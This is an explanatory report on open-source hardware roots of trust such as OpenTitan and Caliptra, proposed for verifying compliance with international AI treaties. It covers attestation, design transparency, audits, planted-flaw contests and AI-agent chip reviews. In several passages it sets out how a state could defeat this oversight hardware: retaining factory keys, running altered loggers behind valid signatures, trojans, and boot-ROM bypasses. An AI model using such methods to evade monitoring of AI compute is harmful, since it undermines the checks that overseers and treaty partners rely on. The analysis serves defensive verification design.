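# Open-source and jointly designed hardware roots of trust for treaty verification

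## What a hardware root of trust does and why rival states might share one

A hardware root of trust is a small circuit with its own cryptographic keys and unchangeable start-up code. The security claims of the rest of the machine depend on it. Most phones, laptops and servers contain one. In everyday commercial use, it lets a machine refuse firmware that its manufacturer never issued, and lets a cloud customer check what software a rented server has loaded before sending it data. Researchers who study international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed the far more demanding use of checking whether states comply with limits on how they train or deploy AI systems. These circuits, in or beside the AI chips, could sign statements about what the chips had done, and other states could check the signatures remotely.

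Rival states might share a hardware root of trust to verify compliance while protecting their secrets. A state that opens its data centres to foreign inspectors may reveal military or commercial secrets. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal arrangement as a trusted third party that inspects everything and reports only whether the rules were kept. They doubt that the major powers could find one, so they propose using hardware instead.

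The literature calls the party whose hardware is checked the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. In a treaty between equals, each state plays both roles. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that both parties have something to hide. The Prover wants to keep its computations private, and the Verifier may want to do the same with its tests. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons contains some of that knowledge, and a Prover that had read the test could train a model to pass it.

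### How an attestation works

The basic operation is attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it is running. The preparations begin in the factory. A random number generator inside the chip produces a secret number, and from it the chip computes two matching keys. The private key stays in the chip and makes signatures. The public key can go to anyone and serves only to check them. The manufacturer, or whoever supervises the manufacturer, enters the public key in a register beside the chip's serial number. (In some designs the factory writes the secret in from outside, which means that the factory has at some moment held a copy.)

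When someone later switches the machine on, the chip runs a short program fixed in its silicon. Before this program hands control to the next piece of software, it puts that software through a hash function, a calculation that condenses a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Change one character of the software and the string comes out quite different, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second program that yields the same string. Engineers call the string a measurement. The second program measures the third in the same way, and so on up to the software that does the machine's real work. In a common scheme the chip folds each measurement into a running record. If $c_k$ is the program loaded at step $k$ and $H$ is the hash function, the record becomes

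$$m_k = H(m_{k-1} \,\|\, H(c_k))$$

where the double bar means joining two strings end to end. The final record depends on every program and on the order of loading. Software that loads late can add to the record but cannot wind it back.

To check what the machine is running, a remote party sends it a fresh random number. The chip signs the record and the number together and returns the result. The remote party looks up the chip's public key in the register, uses it to check the signature, and compares the record with the value the approved software should produce. The random number prevents the machine's owner from reusing an old signature made when the approved software was loaded.

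This check shows only that a holder of the private key signed the record after the random number was sent. The distant party has to find out some other way whether the chip is the key's only holder and whether the record reflects the software that actually loaded, because both depend on the physical chip.

### From a signature to a treaty claim

Under an agreement that requires states to declare their large training runs, a state might want to prove that "this cluster ran only declared workloads". Start-up measurements alone can't prove this, because a machine can load approved software and then accept any job, so the approved software must include a logger. In the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal, this work is done by an auditable "guarantee processor", which sits between an AI chip and the rest of the world and signs its findings. Petrie and colleagues propose combining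 the signed claims of many such processors, so that the Verifier might learn that a model's training stayed under an agreed amount of computation without learning the exact figure.

The Verifier uses four premises to infer that the cluster ran only declared workloads. Every AI chip in the cluster has a processor with a registered key, each processor attests to the approved logging software, that software records every job, and the logged jobs match the declared jobs.

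Suppose the Prover alters the processors so that they attest to the approved logger while running a different one that leaves out certain jobs. The keys are still in the register, the signatures are still valid, and the log still matches the declaration, so checking signatures cannot distinguish the false log from a true one. The Verifier is arguably worse off than it would be without the chip, because it may have sent its inspectors home after trusting the signed log.

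Even a faultless root of trust covers only the machines that contain it, and it does nothing about chips whose owners are unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat monitoring known chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden chips as three separate problems. They cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which located the facilities housing 15% of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips in a search aimed only at large sites. By their reading, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

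Hardware on sale today is a start for the known chips. Confidential computing, which protects data from a machine's operator while the machine processes it, already includes attestation, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell AI chips support it. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but says it might be foolhardy to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort.

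### Two fears

A Verifier fears that the other side can make the chip sign falsehoods. The other side could alter the logging software, but there are other ways. Someone at the factory might keep copies of the private keys, which would let any computer sign as if it were the chip. A laboratory might extract a key from a finished chip. The random number generator might be subtly predictable, so that anyone who knew the weakness could work out every key it produced. Or the silicon might contain a hardware trojan, a hidden change that inspecting the design would not reveal.

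The number of compromised chips needed to cheat depends on the aim. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) think that evading rules on AI development would take a large number of compromised chips, while a few would be enough to break rules on deployment or fine-tuning. Smuggling a powerful model out of the controlled system, they think, might take just one. Confidence that almost all the chips are uncompromised therefore helps a lot in ruling out a secret training run but very little in ruling out the theft of a model.

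The Prover fears that the chip could spy on it or switch off its hardware. A guarantee processor has to see the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip to attest to them, so a state that installs one puts a device that a foreign state can read at the most sensitive point of its own computers. Encrypting the outgoing reports gives little protection if the design includes a hidden second recipient. The signatures could also leak secrets. Many signature schemes use a number that the chip is supposed to pick at random, and a rigged chip could choose that number to hide a few bits of data in each signature.

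Several proposals openly include a way to switch chips off, so a Prover could worry about this even without suspecting a hidden function. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four contain kill-switches. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor could block the AI chip from operating without a firmware update about every three months, and an attempt to open the enclosure could permanently destroy the chip. To address this worry, Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. They also note that a version built only for verification would give states no coercive power they don't already have. These points fairly describe the published design, but they can't reassure a government that suspects the chip contains something the design leaves out.

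A chip made by one side addresses only one of these fears. If each state makes the circuits for its own machines, neither worries about spying or sabotage, but every Verifier must accept signatures from a device that the suspect built. If each state installs circuits made by the other, the signatures are more credible, at least until somebody tampers with the chips after delivery, but every Prover has its rival's hardware inside its data centres. The two states could also both install a single chip designed and made by one country. If that country is the United States, American officials are content as both Prover and Verifier, while China has to accept the risk of spying or sabotage in its own data centres and of false signatures from American ones.

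Such suspicions have some historical basis. Aarne and Petrie recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, the cipher DES and the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. The second case is especially relevant here because an attestation key is only as secret as the random number used to generate it. Whether or not the speculation was right, it concerned public standards that any expert could read.

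The obvious solution is a chip that each side can check for itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical companion to the flexHEG overview, requires that third parties who distrust the designers or manufacturers be able to audit the guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source and name two existing open projects, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points. Aarne and Petrie add that sufficiently suspicious states may reject any design they did not help write and insist on designing a new one jointly, with a justification for every choice.

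### The political setting in late 2026

No AI treaty that uses such a chip exists, and none is publicly under negotiation. The United States and China have held only a few talks on AI. Their officials held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In September, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round of the dialogue in November.

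The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It would be a poor first test for a shared chip in any case, because Harack and colleagues put AI-enabled weapons among the hardest things to verify and expect only limited success even after years of preparation.

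Meanwhile, trade policy is pushing the two countries towards separate AI hardware. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few because it was building its own chip industry. A shared root of trust would therefore have to work in two separate families of AI hardware, and the makers of each would have to agree to include it.

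Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, forecasts a process of at least one to two years that yields technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, but no single arms-control treaty. Its main reason is that in both governments, the people with the skill to evaluate advanced AI models are not the people with authority. A shared chip would probably face the same problem, since each government would need engineers who can examine the design and officials with the authority to accept their conclusions.

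### From a published design to a chip

Publishing a chip's design helps only as far as the design matches the chip the Prover installs, and open-source projects typically publish material from the early steps of making a chip. Designers first write a specification, which describes in words what the chip must do. They turn it into RTL (register-transfer-level code), the human-readable source description of a digital chip. Software translates the RTL into a gate list, or netlist, which names every logic gate and connection. More software places the gates and routes the wires to produce the layout, a file of the geometric shapes in each layer of the chip. For this the designers need the process design kit, a set of rules, models and building blocks that usually belongs to the foundry, the company that makes the chip, and is usually confidential. A specialist shop uses the layout to make masks,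 the stencils through which light prints each layer onto a silicon wafer. The foundry prints and processes the wafer, and someone cuts it into dies, seals each die in a package and tests it.

A government deciding whether to rely on a root-of-trust chip has to settle three questions separately, because evidence on one can't substitute for evidence on the others. The first is whether the design is sound. Reviewers can study the specification and register-transfer-level (RTL) code for errors and backdoors, but a clean review doesn't show what the foundry made. The second is conformity, meaning whether the finished chip contains what its published design specifies and nothing else. A conforming chip can still reproduce a flaw that every reviewer missed. The third is who controls the design and manufacture, including who decides which changes enter the next version, who holds the keys that authorise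 new firmware, and who runs the plant. If all of those people answer to one government, a later update could be untrustworthy even if the current design is sound and the chip conforms to it.

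## What OpenTitan and Caliptra contain and how much of them is public

People who review a chip's design or inspect finished chips depend on what the makers release. The makers of OpenTitan and Caliptra publish far more than is usual for security chips, but what they publish covers the design only up to a stage well before manufacturing.

Google and lowRISC, a not-for-profit engineering company that grew out of the University of Cambridge, started OpenTitan in 2018. Its first chip, Earl Grey, is a separate module that sits on a circuit board beside the processors it protects. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded Caliptra in 2022, and CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open hardware, hosts it. Caliptra is an on-die block, circuitry that companies build into the same silicon as a larger processor.

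### The parts of Earl Grey

Earl Grey's software runs on Ibex, a small 32-bit processor that uses the open RISC-V instruction set. According to OpenTitan's datasheet, the chip has two Ibex cores in lockstep, meaning that both execute the same instructions and a mismatch reveals a disturbance. This guards against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip with a voltage spike or laser pulse to try to make it skip a check. Ibex can also insert dummy instructions between the real ones, and its 100-megahertz clock has deliberate jitter. Both measures make it harder to time such an attack or to infer secrets from the chip's power use.

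The first program to run sits in 32 kilobytes of read-only memory (the boot ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. Another 2 kilobytes of one-time-programmable memory, where a bit set at the factory cannot be cleared, hold the public keys that the boot ROM uses to check later software. A megabyte of flash memory holds the software that can change.

A circuit called the key manager derives keys in steps from a root key installed at the factory. Software can trigger each step but cannot read any of the keys. Other circuits do the cryptographic arithmetic. One handles AES encryption, two compute hashes, and a programmable accelerator for very large numbers handles RSA and elliptic-curve signatures.

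The chip's random numbers begin in a section called the Analog Sensor Top, where a noise circuit produces four parallel streams of raw bits, each at about 50,000 bits a second. Digital circuits run health checks on the raw bits, then use the bits to seed a generator. The RTL of the health checks is public, but the design of the noise circuit is not. The checks can catch a noise circuit that has jammed or become badly biased. Their serious weakness for a treaty chip is that they can't distinguish real noise from a good pseudorandom sequence whose starting value somebody knows.

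The Analog Sensor Top also contains the clocks, the voltage regulators and the sensors that detect physical attacks. Nuvoton, the Taiwanese company that makes Earl Grey, controls the switches for most of these protections, according to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*.

Warnings from the sensors and other parts of the chip go to the alert handler. Software gets the first chance to respond. If it doesn't, the alert handler responds in hardware, which works even when the processor has frozen or is under attack, according to OpenTitan's chip specification.

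Each chip also has a life-cycle state, which controls debugging access and which signing keys the boot ROM accepts. A chip starts in a test state at the factory and moves to a production state before it ships. If a customer sends it back, its maker can put it into a returned-chip state for fault analysis. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* restricts test keys to the test and returned-chip states. A chip in the production state runs only software signed with a production key. A Verifier would want to know the state of every chip it relied on, because a chip that still accepts test keys will run whatever the factory's test engineers sign.

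### From power-on to the owner's software

When the chip powers on, the Analog Sensor Top starts the clocks and Ibex starts executing the boot ROM. At this point, the hardware lets only the boot ROM run. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the next steps. The boot ROM looks in two flash slots for the next program, the ROM extension. It tries the copy with the higher security version first and falls back on the other if the check fails. The program's header specifies a public key, and the boot fails unless the same key is in the one-time-programmable memory and is valid for the chip's life-cycle state.

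Next the boot ROM computes a digest of the program,

$$d = \mathrm{SHA256}(u \,\|\, p)$$

where $p$ is the signed part of the program and $u$ is a set of usage constraints, such as the chip's serial identity or its life-cycle state. The ROM reads $u$ from the hardware and ignores whatever values the header contains. A signer can therefore issue a program that runs on one particular chip and no other. That is handy for repairs, though it would also let whoever holds the signing key prepare special software for a single target.

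The boot ROM then checks the signatures on the digest. Earl Grey uses a hybrid of ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve scheme, and SLH-DSA, a newer scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. If the signatures are valid, the ROM extension takes over, checks the bootloader in the same way, and hands control to it.

The "Silicon Creator", which installed its public keys during manufacture, signs the ROM extension, and the "Silicon Owner" signs the bootloader and everything after it. Ownership of a chip can pass to another organisation, but its Silicon Creator stays the same for life.

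In a treaty the Silicon Owner would presumably be the Prover, so secure boot would do little for the Verifier. It stops outsiders from loading software that the Prover has not signed, but the Prover can sign anything. The Verifier needs the attestation. As the chip starts, the key manager mixes a measurement of each program into the next key, and each key signs a certificate for the one after it. A different bootloader therefore produces a different final key and certificate. So does a ROM extension that the Silicon Creator had prepared for one chip, which the Verifier can detect if it compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.

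### Caliptra's chain of keys

Caliptra uses the same general scheme, an industry standard called DICE, and its specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes the steps. The factory burns a random seed for each chip, in encrypted form, into fuses, which are tiny links that nobody can restore once blown. When the chip powers up, Caliptra's hardware decrypts the seed to recover a secret unique to that chip, derives a first identity key from it, and immediately erases the secret. The chip's maker issues a certificate for this identity during manufacture.

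The boot ROM then derives a second identity key, which also depends on up to 32 bytes of extra randomness that the buyer may add after delivery. It measures the first piece of replaceable firmware and computes a new secret. That firmware does the same for the runtime firmware, which goes on running while the chip works. In simplified form,

$$s_1 = F(s_0,\; H(c_1) \,\|\, z), \qquad s_2 = F(s_1,\; H(c_2))$$

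where $s_0$ is the secret behind the second identity key, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two pieces of firmware, $H$ is a hash function, and $F$ is a keyed hash, whose output nobody can predict without its first input. The term $z$ stands for the chip's security state, including whether its debugging functions are open. Each $s_k$ yields a pair of keys, and the previous private key signs a certificate that contains the new public key and the new measurement.

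A Verifier starts from the manufacturer's certificate and follows the signatures down to the runtime key, reading the measurements along the chain. Because the firmware is public, the Verifier can compile the code itself and check that the measurements match. Altered firmware gets different keys, and it can't forge a certificate that identifies it as the approved firmware, because no layer passes its own secret to the layer above.

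All of this assumes that nobody outside the chip has the seed. A company can let Caliptra's own random number generator produce the seed, supply it from outside, or combine the two. CHIPS Alliance advises manufacturers to consider whether the equipment that injects the seed could give the same one to several chips, or could use the decryption key to leak it. To protect against a leak, Caliptra lets the buyer add extra randomness, and a thief who copied the seed in the factory cannot derive the second identity key without that randomness. This works for a cloud company that distrusts its supplier. In a treaty, however, the buyer is the party under suspicion, and a Prover that had obtained the seed could add the randomness, keep a copy of it, and compute every later key on an ordinary computer.

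Caliptra also depends on the chip around it. In passive mode, the only mode in the first versions, the host chip's own start-up program measures the host's firmware and sends the results to Caliptra, which signs them. The specification's table of threats includes a host that sends manipulated measurements but lists no countermeasure. The threat model also leaves out attackers who open the chip's package. That may be reasonable for a rented server, but much less so when the attacker could be a state with its own semiconductor laboratories.

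### What versions 2.0 and 2.1 added

The roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's slide presentation *Caliptra* dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.0 to April 2025. Version 2.0 lets a company use Caliptra as a larger subsystem with a second microcontroller for the host's own firmware. In this mode, Caliptra authenticates the host's firmware as it streams in and authorises each piece before it runs, which reduces dependence on the host. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced version 2.1 that October. Its main additions were a way to transfer control of a chip to a new owner and L.O.C.K., a system for managing the keys of self-encrypting storage drives.

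Both versions also extended post-quantum cryptography. Most attestation schemes use elliptic-curve signatures, which someone with a large enough quantum computer could forge using only the chip's public key. Version 2.0 added ML-DSA, a signature scheme based on a different mathematical problem, and each certificate in the chain now has both an ML-DSA and an elliptic-curve signature. Version 2.1 added ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on an encryption key.

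Earl Grey is behind Caliptra in quantum-resistant cryptography. Its quantum-resistant signatures protect only the boot process. Lattice-based signatures (the family that includes ML-DSA) are planned for attestation in the second-generation chip, Earl Grey 2. According to OpenTitan's datasheet, that chip also replaces flash and fuses with a newer type of memory. A treaty meant to last decades would probably have to wait for Earl Grey 2, and reviewers would then have to study a substantially different design.

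### Which machines contain them

Nuvoton started making production Earl Grey chips in early 2025, as Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) announced. A year later, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reported that Chromebooks containing the chip were on sale.

Google's data centres matter more for AI than Chromebooks do, but less is public about their use of the chips. In 2025 Google expected to install the chips there shortly after the first Chromebooks received them. In March 2026 it said the work was under way and that it expected to finish later that year. It does not seem to have confirmed since then that the chips are in service. The project's home page, lowRISC's *OpenTitan*, mentions "several Google products and services" without naming them. lowRISC also says the chips are not for sale on the open market, so a government that wanted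 samples would have to take Chromebooks apart or ask the companies for them.

OpenTitan also comes as a block for larger chips, called Darjeeling. lowRISC and its partners released an early version in November 2023, and Rivos, an American company that designs server processors, has adopted the block. According to OpenTitan's timeline, Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had provisioned a root of trust based on Darjeeling. A smaller variant, Peppermint, is for wearables and other low-power devices. lowRISC's *OpenTitan project kicks off the Peppermint integrated root-of-trust for area-constrained SoCs* (2026) schedules Peppermint's design for the second half of 2026, with software and verification to be completed in the first half of 2027.

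It is harder to say which data-centre chips contain Caliptra. Google (2024) describes it as part of the security architecture for the central processors, graphics processors and TPUs (Google's own AI chips) in its infrastructure, but names no models. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft engineering blog, refers to "broad adoption" but names no products. AMD and Nvidia, whose accelerators would matter a great deal to an AI treaty, helped to found the project, but that doesn't show which of their products contain Caliptra. A Verifier would have to ask the manufacturer about each model.

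### What an outsider can read

Reviewers have plenty of public material on the digital part of each design. According to its front page, OpenTitan has more than 446,000 lines of public hardware description code, including tests. The project runs about 40,000 tests in regular overnight sessions and publishes the results. Bryankel puts the full Caliptra subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them in cryptographic circuits and key storage. Each Caliptra release includes test benches and coverage reports, which show how much of the design the tests exercise. Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, has joined OpenTitan to attack the design in the laboratory.

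The table covers both designs, from the written specification to the finished chip and its keys. "Partly" means an outsider can read something useful, but not what the factory used.

| Layer | Earl Grey | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Yes | Yes |
| RTL | Yes, for the digital logic | Yes, except for cells that each chip maker substitutes for its own process |
| Firmware | Yes for the boot ROM and reference firmware; vendors may keep their own software closed | Yes for Caliptra's firmware; the host chip's firmware depends on its maker |
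| Verification tests | Yes, with regular results | Yes, with coverage reports |
| Synthesis scripts | Partly: scripts for programmable test boards | Partly: example scripts |
| Standard cells | No | No |
| Memory and analogue blocks | Partly: interfaces and simulation models | Partly: interfaces; the chip maker supplies the circuits |
| PDK | No | No |
| Layout | No | No; it differs for every host chip |
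| Masks | No | No |
| Key provisioning | Partly: the general method, but not the factory's records | Partly: detailed steps, but not the factory's records |

The synthesis scripts, which turn the RTL into a list of gates, let anyone load OpenTitan onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a user can rearrange. A reviewer in Beijing or Washington can then run the digital design and test its behaviour without permission. But the FPGA only imitates the noise circuit and the flash memory, so the reviewer learns nothing about the real ones from these tests.

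Reviewers also have to choose the right version of the code. The main branch of OpenTitan's repository now contains Earl Grey 2, a chip that doesn't yet exist, while the design that went to the factory is in a separate branch. OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that its licence, Apache 2.0, allows a company to alter the design and keep the changes private. A chip "based on OpenTitan" may therefore differ from the public RTL without violating the licence. CHIPS Alliance intends companies to adopt Caliptra's code unmodified, and Caliptra's four founders, who also settle major technical disputes, control the use of the name.

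### Why publication stops before the layout

lowRISC was open about the limit from the start. Its 2019 launch statement, lowRISC's *Announcing OpenTitan, the First Transparent Silicon Root of Trust*, promised to open virtually everything up to the "foundry boundary", and Google (2019) spoke of building the "logical design" in public.

Beyond that boundary, much of the material belongs to other companies. A layout consists largely of copies of standard cells, which are ready-drawn shapes for individual gates, along with memory blocks and analogue circuits. Foundries and specialist suppliers own these drawings and license them in confidence. Publishing the finished layout would reveal the drawings and a good deal about the foundry's process. lowRISC warns companies building on OpenTitan that they will have to obtain the entropy source, memories, power circuits and some vendor software from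 suppliers, and that these are typically closed. The root key and the raw randomness both come from closed parts of the chip.

An outsider can't compute the layout from the RTL alone, because the layout also depends on the cell library, the design software and its version, and hundreds of settings. Two competent teams that start from identical RTL will produce chips that behave alike but look quite different under a microscope.

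Caliptra poses a further obstacle because it has no single layout. Each company builds the block into its own chip, using its own manufacturing process, and the block's gates are mixed in with the host chip's billions of gates. CHIPS Alliance explicitly excludes foundry components, analogue circuits and physical design from the project's scope. Publishing the layout of Caliptra in an AI accelerator would expose at least part of the accelerator. Earl Grey's layout would be easier to disclose because it covers one small security chip. In principle, Nuvoton and its suppliers could agree to show it to a treaty's inspectors in confidence.

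One research project has opened slightly more of the chip design process. *Open Se Cura* describes an auditable root of trust built from OpenTitan components, with measurements from selected components that the team had made in a 16-nanometre process. The team used open software for the physical design where it could and closed tools elsewhere. Its platform can also work with open PDKs, and using one would remove the main legal barrier to publishing a layout. To move Earl Grey to an open PDK, however, engineers would have to lay out the whole chip again and find open replacements for its flash memory, one-time-programmable memory and noise circuit.

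## What public review of a security chip finds and misses

The buyer of an ordinary security chip cannot check the vendor's description of it or any certificate from a laboratory that the vendor paid. If the vendor publishes the RTL and firmware, people with no tie to the company can look for errors and rerun the vendor's tests. The buyer then no longer has to trust the vendor's account of what the design contains, and a vendor that wanted to plant a weakness in the design would have to leave it where any expert could find it.

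Public review helps only if somebody competent reads the code, and few people can review hardware for security. Attackers can read it too. *SYNFI* (2022), a study of fault attacks on OpenTitan, acknowledges that an open design may show them where to attack, and concludes that the design's defences need rigorous verification. A skilled saboteur would also make a deliberate weakness look like an ordinary engineering choice.

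### Audits of Caliptra

In 2023 Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group to examine Caliptra's firmware. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) reports 26 findings from 30 person-days of work by two consultants. Half were informational and two were of high severity, including one in the boot ROM. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with its host chip, and a malicious host could interfere with it so that Caliptra checked a clean firmware image and then ran a malicious one. By mid-October the Caliptra team had fixed every finding except a minor one, whose risk it accepted.

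The consultants did not have time to read all of the hundreds of firmware passages in which the programmers had switched off Rust's memory checks, so they concentrated on those an attacker could reach. They also had to work from an outdated version of one specification, because only members of an industry body could read the current draft. They looked briefly at the elliptic-curve circuit, but the RTL was outside the audit's scope. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists an audit of the RTL, boot ROM and firmware among the project's benefits.

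In August 2026 the Caliptra project disclosed another gap between checking firmware and loading it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, version 2.1 of the boot ROM did not check where in memory an update was waiting. An attacker who already controlled the subsystem's second microcontroller could alter the firmware after Caliptra had verified it. Attestation would still report the verified version, so a Verifier would receive a false signed report. Most criminals would not have that control, but a Prover owns the machine and might well be able to gain it. The boot ROM also cannot be patched in chips that have already been made.

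A flaw disclosed in June was easier to repair because it was in replaceable firmware. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) describes an incorrectly checked return value that let an attacker bypass verification of the microcontroller's firmware during an update done without a restart.

Public code can also go a long time without anyone reading it carefully. CrypTech is an open-source device for storing an organisation's most valuable cryptographic keys. Its firmware was already public when Cure53, a German security company, audited it and found five vulnerabilities, three of which it rated critical and two high.

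### Attacks on finished chips

Reading code can't show how a chip will respond to a physical attack, such as a laser pulse. In *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, Fraunhofer AISEC describes its tests of engineering samples and production versions of Earl Grey. The testers assumed a very strong attacker with physical possession of the chip. They etched and milled the packages to expose the silicon and located critical circuits by the faint light that working transistors emit. They then tried to extract keys by measuring the chip's physical emissions, and to divert program execution with laser and electromagnetic pulses. Their targets included the Ibex processor, the memory and the cryptographic accelerators.

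The results are much less public than the method. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* mentions "several hardening measures" that will benefit later versions, but neither account describes a specific flaw or fix. A foreign government therefore can't tell whether the testers found trivial problems or recovered a key. Fraunhofer AISEC is also an official partner of the project, so Beijing might not regard the institute as independent.

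A government with its own laboratory could repeat the tests. lowRISC publishes the test software and analysis scripts so that outside laboratories can use the same procedure, but they would still need to obtain chips.

The evaluation of TROPIC01, another open security chip, is more informative because the testers published what they broke. The chip's maker, Tropic Square, publishes its RTL and firmware. *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, by Ledger Donjon, a research team at a hardware wallet company, describes using a laser on commercial samples to skip the firmware's signature check. The team could then run any firmware, but the hardware that protects stored secrets withstood the attack.

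### Contests with planted flaws

An audit can't show what share of the flaws the auditors missed. Contests give a better estimate, because the organisers plant flaws and so know what there is to find. At Hack@DAC and Hack@CHES, which are held alongside academic conferences, teams receive the register-transfer-level (RTL) code of an altered OpenTitan design and look for the planted flaws. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta et al., 2026) describes the findings from the 2024 and 2025 events.

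Several of the planted flaws would ruin a treaty chip. One left debugging functions open in the production state, and the team found it by running OpenTitan's existing tests. Another forced the failure signals of a randomness check to constant values, so the check could never raise an alarm. The team found it by fuzzing, which means feeding a design many automatically varied inputs. A third set a single parameter in the AES circuit to 1, which made it possible to disable masking, a defence that splits secrets into random shares so that power measurements reveal less. The team found it with help from the language model GPT-4o. Such a change could easily pass for an ordinary setting in a design with thousands of parameters.

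No single method found all of these flaws, and Paria and colleagues do not say how many planted flaws they missed. The contests also make flaws look easier to find than they are, because participants know that flaws exist and can compare the altered code with the original OpenTitan code online. If a backdoor were present from the first published version, reviewers would have no clean original to compare it with.

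### What a formal proof establishes

Testing tries some inputs, whereas formal verification covers all of them. Suppose a government wants proof that firmware can never read a certain key. It isn't enough to prove that the chip never returns the key itself, because a malicious circuit could return the key with every bit flipped, or one bit at a time. A better property compares two imaginary copies of the design that hold different keys and receive the same inputs. If firmware can learn anything about the key, the copies must at some moment give it different answers. The property to prove is therefore

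$$R_t(k, x) = R_t(k', x) \quad \text{for all } k, k', x, t$$

where $k$ and $k'$ are two keys, $x$ is a sequence of inputs, and $R_t$ is what firmware reads at clock cycle $t$. Software translates the RTL and the property into a logical formula and searches for a violation. If the search succeeds, it yields a cycle-by-cycle example of the leak. If it completes without finding one, no such leak exists in the RTL, under the assumptions built into the formula. (A search limited to the first hundred cycles rules out leaks in those cycles only.)

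Paria and colleagues used a similar check on a contest design and found a path by which software could read the shares of an AES key. But the property as written above is too strict for a working encryption circuit. Firmware has to read the encrypted output, which depends on the key, so an engineer must exempt that output from $R_t$. A design that leaked the key through the exempted register would then pass the check.

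Choosing the right property to prove can take several attempts. In *VeriCHERI* (2024), researchers set out to prove that software on a security-enhanced version of Ibex could not escape its memory limits. Their first proof failed because they had not listed every place in the processor that could hold a memory permission. After several rounds they had found 40 such places. They also found a store instruction that could write outside its permitted range, and a setup guide that gave the wrong setting for the pin that turns the protection on.

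A proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state. A proof about the chip's logic also doesn't prevent an attacker from recovering a key by measuring the chip's power use. Later design steps can undo a defence. The software that turns RTL into gates removes logic that appears redundant, and many defences against fault attacks consist of redundant checks. Fraunhofer AISEC warns in a study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security that such optimisation can compromise protective measures. A proof about RTL also can't reveal a change made during manufacture.

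### Language models as reviewers

Language models are easing the shortage of reviewers. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents built to review roots of trust. Some agents search the source files for flaws, another tries to refute each suspected flaw, and another writes a test that triggers it in the project's own simulator. Every agent receives a short description of what the project is meant to protect and from whom.

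Maintainers of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT (an open firmware project for servers) confirmed 64 of the findings as previously unknown security bugs. Of these, 37 came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware and may include duplicates. One scan of Earl Grey's top-level RTL, covering 100 files, cost about $146 and produced five findings, all of which the maintainers confirmed. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details until the projects have dealt with the flaws, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether the chips on sale contain them.

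The researchers also tested how much the system misses by running it on Caliptra code from before the developers fixed 34 security bugs. All the fixes came after the models' training data ended. The system found 10 of the bugs with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with the more capable Gemini 4 Argon. With Flash, an agent noticed the boot ROM flaw disclosed in August, but the system's final review dismissed it.

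Repeated scans kept turning up new problems. Five scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware with Flash produced 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one scan and 5 in exactly two. Ecologists use counts like these to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Their usual formula gives

$$\frac{4}{5} \cdot \frac{16^2}{2 \cdot 5} \approx 20$$

further issues, as a rough minimum, that the same model would report if the scans continued. Bugs that this model can never recognise are not in that figure.

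Experts also disagreed about what counts as a security bug. When more than one Caliptra maintainer judged the same finding, they agreed 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. One gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the flaw on its own, without others, while another counted a missing precaution as a flaw in itself. American and Chinese reviewers could have the same dispute with far more at stake, so they would need to agree on a definition first.

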